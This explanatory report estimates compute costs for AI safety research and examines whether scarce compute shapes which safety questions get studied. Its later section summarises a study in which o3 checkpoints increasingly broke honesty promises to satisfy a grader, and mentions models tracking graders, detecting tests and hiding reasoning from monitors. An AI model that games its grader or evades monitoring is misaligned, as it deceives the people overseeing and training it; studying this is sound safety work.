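Researchers can usually estimate a project's compute to within a factor of two or three before running anything. They choose a model, decide how many times they will train and run it, and count the tokens in each run. They then multiply the tokens per run by the number of runs, convert the total to GPU-hours and then to money, and add an allowance for failed runs.

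### From tokens to GPU-hours

The amount of arithmetic in a run depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Two approximations cover most cases:

- Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token.
- Running a finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

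Running a model takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes another 4, for a total of 6, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 1.3 billion × 100 billion, or 7.8 × 10²⁰, operations.

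An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, half its 8-bit speed. Real jobs run well below this peak because chips wait for data and for each other. A convenient round figure is 10¹⁸ operations per H100-hour, which assumes 28% of the peak. An A100-hour gives a little under a third as much.

This rule gives 780 H100-hours for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 1,620 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports about 1,000 and 2,200 hours for runs of these sizes. The estimates are roughly a quarter too low, but close enough for planning.

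The price of a GPU-hour is less predictable. H100s rented for $3.28 an hour on September 7, 2026, 22% more than a month earlier (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). For a project starting in late 2026, $3 is a more realistic figure than $2.

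### When the approximations fail

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32.6 billion for each token, according to *Kimi K2.5*, a technical summary of a later model with the same core. The amount of arithmetic depends on the 32.6 billion, but the chips need enough memory for all 1.04 trillion. Sending tokens to different experts also takes time that the approximations leave out. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), models with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours to train as matched models with one expert, and the chips ran at 22% of their peak speed instead of 35.7%.

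The figure of 2 operations is most accurate when a model reads existing text, because the chips can process many tokens at once. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory. Writing can therefore take more than ten times as much chip time as estimated. Very long texts also take more compute than estimated, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these comparisons roughly double the compute needed to read a text of about 30,000 tokens.

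The error goes in the other direction for retraining methods that leave the original parameters fixed and train a small add-on. These methods need about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, and much less memory. With so many exceptions, it is safest to time a short test run and scale up the result, as the better applicants for public supercomputers do.

### Repeats and failed runs

Beginners' most common mistake is probably to estimate the compute for one run when the project needs twenty. For *Invariant Atoms* (2026), an interpretability paper on seven families of language models, collecting the data from one model took 20 to 30 minutes on an A100, and training the tool that analysed it took about two hours. One pass through all seven models would therefore take about 17 GPU-hours. The reported experiments took about 350 GPU-hours because they also included runs with different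 settings and random seeds, and comparisons with other methods.

Published totals often also leave out failures. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours behind a released model but excludes tests, discarded runs and retries. Budgeting twice the cost of the planned runs is reasonable for a method that already works, but a new method may need much more. At the three companies whose spending Epoch AI compared, total research compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final training runs.

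### Interpretability

Much of the compute in interpretability goes to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often read, such as one that is active when the text is about hacking. At each layer of a model, every token produces a list of numbers, called activations. The autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one, sets most of the entries to zero, and tries to rebuild the original from the few that remain. Training minimises

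‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features),

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets how strongly training favours fewer features. An autoencoder that turns n numbers into m features has about 2 × n × m parameters. The total cost is the cost of running the model to collect activations plus the cost of training the autoencoder on them.

Training one sparse autoencoder can take little compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training one on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single H100. Evaluation took far more compute than training because the researchers ran six evaluations on many snapshots of each autoencoder. They used about 84 H100-hours to train 16 autoencoders on language models and 500 to 650 H100-hours to evaluate them.

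Covering a whole family of models is much more expensive. Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². On H100s this would take around 65,000 GPU-hours, or $195,000 at $3 an hour. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

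Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first version. Some of the new tools follow features across several layers, and the computation they need would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025)
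describe cutting this to roughly proportional growth by skipping calculations with zeros. They also started the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones.

Smaller teams have to leave out part of the work. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 14 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which together have about the peak speed of two H100s. It covered every layer of the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion version. Other researchers can now avoid much of this work, because *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides free autoencoders for all layers of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

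### One project at two scales

Suppose a researcher wants to find the features that make a model refuse harmful requests, then turn them up and down to see whether its refusals change. He and colleagues did a version of this with their autoencoders. The project has three parts:

- **Collecting activations.** The model reads 3 billion tokens, and the researcher records the activations at one layer.
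- **Training autoencoders.** The researcher trains six, at two levels of sparsity with three random seeds each. Each has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations.
- **Testing features.** The researcher tries 20 features at five strengths on 500 prompts, which makes 50,000 answers.

The small version uses Qwen3-1.7B on four A100s. Each layer produces 2,048 activations per token, so an autoencoder with 32,768 features has 2 × 2,048 × 32,768, or 134 million, parameters. The large version uses Kimi K2 Thinking, where each layer produces 7,168 activations per token and each autoencoder has 1.64 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, Kimi takes up about 520 gigabytes, which fits on eight 80-gigabyte H100s but not on four.

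*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a measured speed of 14,000 tokens per second for collecting activations from Kimi on eight GPUs. At that speed, reading 3 billion tokens takes 59.5 hours, or 476 GPU-hours. The approximation gives 196 GPU-hours, which is too low by a factor of 2.4 if Goodfire used H100s.

This estimate assumes that Qwen generates 2,000 tokens per second on each A100, and that Kimi generates 1,000 per second on all eight H100s together. Kimi also generates more tokens per answer because it reasons at length before it replies.

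| Step | Qwen3-1.7B, four A100s | Kimi K2 Thinking, eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 1.7 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Operations to read 3 billion tokens | 2 × 1.7 billion × 3 billion = 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 32.6 billion × 3 billion = 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU-hours to read them | 32 | 476 (measured speed) |
| Operations to train six autoencoders | 6 × 6 × 134 million × 3 billion = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 6 × 1.64 billion × 3 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
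| GPU-hours to train them | 46 | 178 |
| Tokens to write in the tests | 50,000 × 400 = 20 million | 50,000 × 2,000 = 100 million |
| GPU-hours to write them | 3 | 222 |
| Planned runs, total GPU-hours | 81 | 876 |
| Doubled for trials and failures | 162 | 1,752 |
| Time on these chips | 41 hours | 9 days |
| Rental cost | $240 at $1.50 an hour | $5,300 at $3 an hour |

The small estimate is plausible. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that one autoencoder for the same Qwen model, with four times as many features, took 116 A100-hours. Another, with the same training text and the same ratio of features to activations, took 352 A100-hours on a slightly smaller model, so an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three even when the plan is right.

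The large version costs $5,300, about 22 times as much as the small one, although Kimi has about 600 times as many parameters. The difference in cost is smaller because Kimi uses only a small fraction of its trillion parameters for each token. The requirements that are harder to meet than the cost are eight connected GPUs with enough memory, about 33 terabytes of storage for the compressed activations, and an engineer who can modify the software that runs the model.

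The cost rises quickly if the project grows. Training six autoencoders for each of Kimi's 61 layers would bring the total, after doubling, to about 23,000 GPU-hours, or $69,000. Saving the activations would take about 2 petabytes of storage.

### Agent evaluations

The cost of an agent evaluation is easier to estimate in dollars than in computing operations, because an outside tester usually pays a company per token and doesn't know how many parameters the company's model has. The cost is the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Tokens per attempt are the hardest to estimate, because the model processes the whole record so far at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.5 million. Companies often charge less for repeated text, which can reduce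 the bill considerably.

The best-documented costs come from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). These figures may be inaccurate, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found inconsistent cost accounting in the leaderboard's records and recalculated the costs from token counts.

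Costs vary widely around the median. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, costs between $7.80 and $2,829. An evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The software around the model also affects the cost. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 got 40% of the tasks right, while one built on a different model and different software got 42% for $171.

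These benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, but testing whether an agent misbehaves also uses tokens and may need more repeats. A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing something an agent does 1% of the time. At $1.84 per attempt, one scenario costs about $550. A thorough evaluation might have a hundred scenarios, which would cost about $55,000.

Longer tasks raise the cost much further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Testers can save money by stopping agents early, but they may underestimate what a model can do. One recent model could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes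 when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take about four hours when it had 50 million. A safety team that could afford only the smaller budget would have judged the model to be much less dangerous.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, shows how much it can cost to test an AI agent. One successful attempt took 14 hours and cost $251, while an attempt at one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. The public ranking uses 30 tasks with three attempts at each, so testing one model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost $251, and $234,000 if every attempt cost $2,600.

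A safety project's cost also includes staff time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full evaluation takes about 1,000 attempts. These could in theory finish in a day, but the evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and people have to check whether the agent cheated.

### Experiments that retrain a model

Alignment researchers often retrain a model to see whether a new method makes it behave better, or to make it behave badly on purpose and test whether they can detect the problem. The compute required depends mostly on how much text they train it on. Retraining a model of 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or between two and three H100-hours. Testing 20 variations with three seeds each would take about 144 H100-hours and cost $430.

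Larger studies soon reach thousands of GPU-hours. *CORTEX* (2026) trains models to keep different skills in separate parts. It isn't an alignment paper, but the work is similar. Its experiments took about 930 H100-hours on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using four GPUs at a time, and about 8,300 H100-hours on a 32-billion-parameter one, using 16. The model was four times as large and took about nine times as many GPU-hours.

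Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, which is slow. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that one production run of reinforcement learning for an Indian model took 763 GPU-hours on H200s, a faster version of the H100. The model's supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, took about 17,200 GPU-hours. So reinforcement learning doesn't always take the most compute, though this run was only 40 steps.

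Some questions require training a model from scratch, such as whether removing dangerous material from the training text makes a model safer. Comparing filtered and unfiltered text with three seeds each, using a 2.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, would take six runs of 2,200 H100-hours each, or about $40,000. A single run for a model like Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens would take at least 2.9 million H100-hours and cost $8.8 million. Even the largest British award for outside researchers would cover less than half of that run.

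### Theory

Theoretical work needs almost no compute by comparison. A researcher can do most of the work on paper when proving that a training method can't reward deception, or defining what it means for a model to accept correction. Some theorists also test their ideas on artificial data where they know the right answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes 35 autoencoders trained on such data in under 20 H100-hours total. Theorists who use AI models to search for proofs must pay for tokens, and a long search with a strong model could cost more than some of the experiments above.

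### Which costs are falling and which are rising

The cost of testing a model of a given ability is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 to better methods, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

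A safety test that costs $1,000 could therefore cost $100 to $200 a year later on a model as capable as the original, and $3,000 to $18,000 on the newest one. Researchers can use the cheaper model to study behaviour that older models already show, such as cheating on coding tests, but they have to pay the higher price to find out whether the newest model is dangerous.

More efficient testing methods save more compute on some projects than on others. For tests with short, fixed questions, researchers can cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. For agents, choosing tasks of medium difficulty cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves tokens by predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, then stopping the attempt. These shortcuts suit comparisons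 between models but are riskier in a safety test, where the tester may be looking for something rare that happens near the end of a long task.

Good engineering can save more than either. Goodfire could collect its 3 billion tokens of activations in six hours on ten groups of eight GPUs, where a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. But this requires skilled engineers, and a rise in GPU rental prices can cancel part of the savings.

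### What fits where

A university group with four A100s has about 2,900 GPU-hours a month if the chips never stop, worth around 900 hours on H100s.

| Project | Approximate compute or cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Little or none | A laptop |
| Refusal features in Qwen3-1.7B | 162 A100-hours | University group |
| *Invariant Atoms*, seven model families | 350 A100-hours | University group |
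| One agent on eight leaderboard benchmarks | $800 | University group with money for tokens |
| *CORTEX* experiments, 8 billion parameters | 930 H100-hours | University group, for just over a month |
| Refusal features in Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,752 H100-hours | Shared cluster |
| *CORTEX* experiments, 32 billion parameters | 8,300 H100-hours | Shared cluster |
| Gemma Scope | 65,000 H100-hours | Lab, or a large public award |
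| One model on *MirrorCode* | $23,000–$234,000 | Lab, or a well-funded testing organisation |
| Training a model like Kimi K2 from scratch | At least 2.9 million H100-hours | Lab |

The kind of resource a project needs can matter as much as the amount. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, so their groups might find 350 hours on their own chips easier to get than $800 for tokens. Some projects need little compute but can only be done inside a lab. For example, finding the refusal features of a model whose weights the lab keeps private might take just a few thousand GPU-hours.

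## How to tell whether scarce compute decides which safety questions are studied

Researchers with few chips run smaller experiments than researchers with many. It is harder to show that they also study different questions, or that important safety questions go unanswered as a result. The best survey suggests that a shortage of compute often leads AI researchers to change a project and less often to reject one, but it didn't cover safety research separately.

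### The claim and who makes it

Scarce compute causes neglect of important safety questions only if three things are true. First, researchers with little compute choose questions they can study with small models, pure theory or methods that need little compute, and would choose others if they had more chips. Second, the labs don't take up the questions these researchers leave. Third, some of those questions matter a great deal for safety. If a PhD student gives up a study of large models for lack of chips and Google DeepMind then does the same study, the question still gets answered.

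Concern about scarce compute began with the question of who gets to do AI research. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. Based on the text of the papers, they argued that unequal access to compute was separating large firms from less prestigious universities, which they called the "compute divide".

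Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to safety in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They expect universities to scrutinise the most influential models less, which would be a loss because academics are more independent of the companies and more likely to publish a model's flaws. They want public compute schemes to prioritise interpretability, safety and security, among other work that companies may neglect. Marciniak (2026) similarly argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that groups without industrial amounts of compute can study small models and efficient methods, but may be unable to check claims about frontier systems. Marciniak reviewed existing research, so the paper adds no new evidence for this claim.

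### What would count as evidence

If scarce compute affects which safety questions researchers study, those with a lot of compute should study different questions from those with little. This difference is the easiest sign to check but the weakest evidence, because people who want to study large models tend to take jobs at companies that have them. The two groups would therefore differ even if nobody had ever given up a question for lack of compute.

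Evidence that researchers change topics when they get compute would be more convincing. A study could compare the topics researchers work on after winning a compute grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one, over the same period. Britain's Gateway route may offer an even better test, because UKRI chooses partly by lot when demand is high. Among applicants with the same chance in the lottery, a later difference in topics would probably be due to the compute. If 20% of the losers and 35% of the winners went on to work with large models, a study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A Gateway award might also be too small and too short to change anyone's plans. Nobody seems to have done a study like this on safety researchers.

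Researchers can also name the projects they dropped, as one of Kahn's sources did in general terms for OpenAI's Superalignment team. These reports are most useful when they include the question, the model, the GPU-hours needed and whether anyone else did the work later. A vague complaint is weaker evidence, partly because it is more comfortable to blame a lack of chips than to admit that an idea was bad. Lists of dropped projects can also miss some of the effect, because someone who has never had more than four GPUs may not think of a project that needs 400.

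### Studies of compute and research topics

Besiroglu and colleagues compared topics by counting terms related to compute, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest fields of machine learning. When these terms were 10% more common in a field, the share of papers written only by academics was 1.73% lower. In language modelling, it was 2.76% lower. In a separate dataset of 650 notable models, academic labs' share of the most compute-intensive models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

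This fits the claim, but a paper stops being "academic-only" as soon as one company researcher joins the team, so the share could fall even if no academic changed topic. Collaboration itself may also change topics. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 AI papers with published code and found that mixed teams of academics and company researchers seem to choose questions much as companies do. Those academics might be following their partners' interests, or they might have sought out the partners to get access to their chips.

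Besiroglu and colleagues also found academics turning to models that companies had already trained. One was BERT, an open language model from Google. The number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021 to 65, or about 3% of the total. Researchers who can't train a large model have a good reason to study a free one, but BERT was a standard point of comparison by then, so researchers with plenty of chips had reasons to study it too.

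*Chasing Compute*, a more recent study by Hao, Huang and colleagues, reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more compute were more likely to be accepted, but compute wasn't correlated with a paper's field or method. This is weak evidence against the claim that scarce compute decides which safety questions are studied. The sample would miss researchers who couldn't work on foundation models at all because they lacked chips, and a broad label like "language" doesn't show whether a safety question was about a small model or a large one. Many papers also report their hardware poorly, and the team relied on GPT-4o to extract it.

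The most direct evidence comes from *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey of American AI researchers about what had held up their work. It received 410 complete responses, two thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones. Most of the answers date from June 2022. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least "sometimes" revised a project because they lacked compute, and 57% had rejected a project for that reason at least once. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

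Respondents to the survey by Gelles and colleagues also prioritized talent over compute. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first spend the extra money on researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first spend it on compute. Talent was very or extremely important to the success of their most recent significant project for 90% of respondents, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. A report from CSET, where Gelles and colleagues work, reaches the same conclusions, but it isn't independent support because it uses the same survey.

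The survey could still understate how much compute affects what researchers study. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". That person could truthfully report never having rejected a project for lack of compute, even though compute had influenced every choice. The same respondent thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects, but those projects may matter less than the ones left out.

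Heavy users of compute, however, worried more about future access than other respondents and changed their plans more often for lack of chips. Academics among them worried most. Safety researchers who work on large models probably resemble this group more than they resemble the average respondent. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people studied large language models, so its averages are a poor guide to safety research today.

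*Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) tested whether scientists are more likely to adopt AI if their organisation has a compute cluster. According to Trišović and Sivaloganathan, social ties were the main driver of adoption and access to compute was not. Adopting AI as a tool in biology is very different from choosing a safety question, but the result is a reason not to assume that compute determines what scientists do.

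### Other reasons a question goes unstudied

Of the rival explanations, access to the models is the easiest to confuse with compute, because the large labs have both. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce frontier models because companies keep them secret. More chips wouldn't remove that secrecy. One can separate the two explanations by asking what a group could do with the chips but no access, and then with access but no extra chips.

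A lack of staff can also limit research, even when researchers complain about a lack of chips. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters need dedicated engineers, while PhD students usually work alone or in small teams. A group given 1,000 chips might not be able to keep them running. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one AI researcher called human time "a very key constraint on progress".

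Two other interviewees thought the hard part of coming up with research ideas was telling the good ones from the bad. Researchers often have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is good, so a shortage of ideas is difficult to separate from a shortage of compute. A team with more chips can test ten weak ideas and keep the best one, which may make the team look more creative to outsiders.

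Because of publication incentives, a shortage of compute can affect which topics researchers choose. One of Gelles and colleagues' respondents complained that reviewers often reject papers for limited experiments when the authors had run out of compute. If that is common, and Hao and colleagues' finding on acceptance suggests it may be, a researcher with four GPUs has a reason to choose a topic where reviewers expect small experiments. Compute would then influence which questions are studied, even though the researcher could have done a smaller version of the project they passed over.

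Funders' preferences can also influence which questions researchers study. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund accepted about 7% of applications, so applicants had good reason to propose work the institute seemed to favor. Since grants often pay for compute as well as salaries, a researcher who changes topic after winning one may be following the funder's interests rather than responding to the extra compute. A lottery that gives out only compute would avoid some of this confusion.

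### Safety papers at the main conferences

Safety research has grown quickly at three of the largest AI conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML. The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999. A language model classified 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness is unclear, but a 25-fold rise in share is too large to be mostly classification error.

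The number of safety papers nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, when a typical academic had about four GPUs, so a lack of compute doesn't keep people out of safety research altogether. Most of the newcomers don't seem to depend on specialist safety groups for chips. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. The true number could be higher, because the search could miss an acknowledgement in an appendix.

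A rising total says little about which safety questions people chose. The breakdown by field is more useful.

| Field | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) | 286 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (mostly theory) | 27 |
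| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 5 |

The four largest fields, which make up 73% of the safety papers, include a lot of work that a university group can do on a small open model. We would expect this if scarce compute decided which questions are studied. But we would also expect plenty of theory, which needs little compute, and agent foundations has only about 1% of the papers. Training a small model to misbehave can take just a few GPU-hours, yet the field that covers this work is the smallest in the table. Other explanations fit these low numbers better. Some of the fields are new, their researchers often publish in blog posts or at workshops, and the count puts each paper in only one field, so a study of a deliberately deceptive model may appear under deception.

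Funders' preferences probably explain part of the pattern, but not most of it. Only 120 papers, or about 5%, acknowledge Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited charitable funder. The free release of capable models likely contributed to the pattern too, because it let people study language models without training their own.

For conference research as a whole, the evidence weakly suggests that compute isn't the main influence on whether people work on safety. It doesn't show whether compute influences which safety questions they pick. Someone could find out more by recording the model size and GPU-hours used for each of the 2,328 safety papers, then comparing authors who had large clusters with those who didn't.

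### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A study of OpenAI's o3 model shows that researchers can be unable to study a question for reasons other than compute. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and the model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even if its users or developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. They wanted to know whether it increases during training.

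It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore retrained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model follows the grader:

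gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it.

They applied this to checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that trained o3 to be more capable, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish a task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more on average as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

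The retraining took little compute because the researchers trained only a small add-on to each model, using about 20 million tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish o3's size, but the researchers also used gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. At 4 operations per parameter per token, retraining it once would take at most about 10 H100-hours. The coding tests involved three habits, such as a preference for double quotes, and two opposite sets of documents for each pair of authorities. If the researchers tested all six possible pairs, they needed 36 retrained models per checkpoint, or up to about 350 H100-hours. They would also have needed to generate about 150,000 answers per checkpoint, which probably took more compute than the retraining. A shared academic cluster could still handle a study of this size.

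Apollo Research, a safety organisation outside OpenAI, could study the o3 checkpoints because it worked with OpenAI on the project. A grant of chips would not have given it access to them. Much of the other evidence that Højmark and colleagues cite on this question also comes from inside labs. For instance, Anthropic used the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 to find signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

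With enough compute, an outside group could partly make up for lack of access by training an open model with reinforcement learning, saving checkpoints and running the same tests. That might show whether reward-seeking tends to grow during such training, but it couldn't show what happened to o3, and few outsiders could match the scale or variety of a lab's training. Some related questions need even less compute. For example, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model, which anyone can download. So the evidence strongly suggests that access is the constraint on studying how a particular lab's model changed during training. Both access and compute matter for the general question of whether such training tends to increase reward-seeking.

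### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand how neural networks work by splitting them into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made this change partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

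The other reasons concern new needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers can't rely on reading it to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs people to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems.

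A lack of chips isn't among these reasons, and Anthropic has far more chips than any university. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it has an advantage and can measure its progress. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites as an influential example Anthropic's use of interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. If two of the best-supplied teams in the field move away from the same goal, scarce compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle to reaching it.

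Compute may still be part of the difficulty. Gemma Scope's autoencoders took about 15% as much compute as training the model. At that ratio, autoencoders for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 15 million H100-hours, or about nine days of all the compute that Anthropic's safety researchers had in July 2026, on the middle estimate. A lab could do that occasionally, but it would get a long list of features, not a full explanation. The case is therefore moderate evidence that the limits of current methods and more urgent work drove the decision. The evidence isn't stronger because teams rarely publish every reason for a decision, and "difficult" can also mean that the work needs a lot of compute.

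Better methods could make the original goal look practical again. Goodfire has argued that individual neurons, the basic units of these networks, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recounts that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Outside researchers can test this on open models with fairly little compute, but they can't tell whether it holds for the labs' own models, whose designs are secret.

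## How to estimate what more safety compute would buy, and at whose expense

If a lab gave its safety researchers four times as much compute and changed nothing else, their work would probably speed up by much less than four times, because people would still have to design the experiments and interpret the results. A rough formula gives a speedup of about 1.9 times, though nobody has measured it for safety research. The extra compute would usually have to come from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) works out which would cost less.

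### A formula for the return

The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It describes how fast a lab finds better algorithms:

pace = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling only the compute multiplies the pace by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Labour here means how fast the staff work, so four times the labour means that everyone thinks, writes and codes four times as fast, which is worth more than having four times as many people.

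Greenblatt is guessing at the exponents and finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for either input. The choice greatly affects how much a safety team could expect to gain from more chips.

| Exponent on compute | Pace with twice the compute | Pace with four times the compute | Compute needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.45 | 1.37 times | 1.9 times | 4.7 times |
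| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |

The exponent for safety research surely varies by field. It must be close to zero for someone proving theorems on paper and could be high for a team that trains autoencoders on every layer of a large model. A lab could estimate it for one team by changing the team's compute, then dividing the logarithm of the ratio of new to old pace by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old compute. If doubling compute led the team to finish 25% more experiments, the exponent would be about 0.32. Measuring pace is the hard part, because a team with more chips may run larger experiments instead of more of them.

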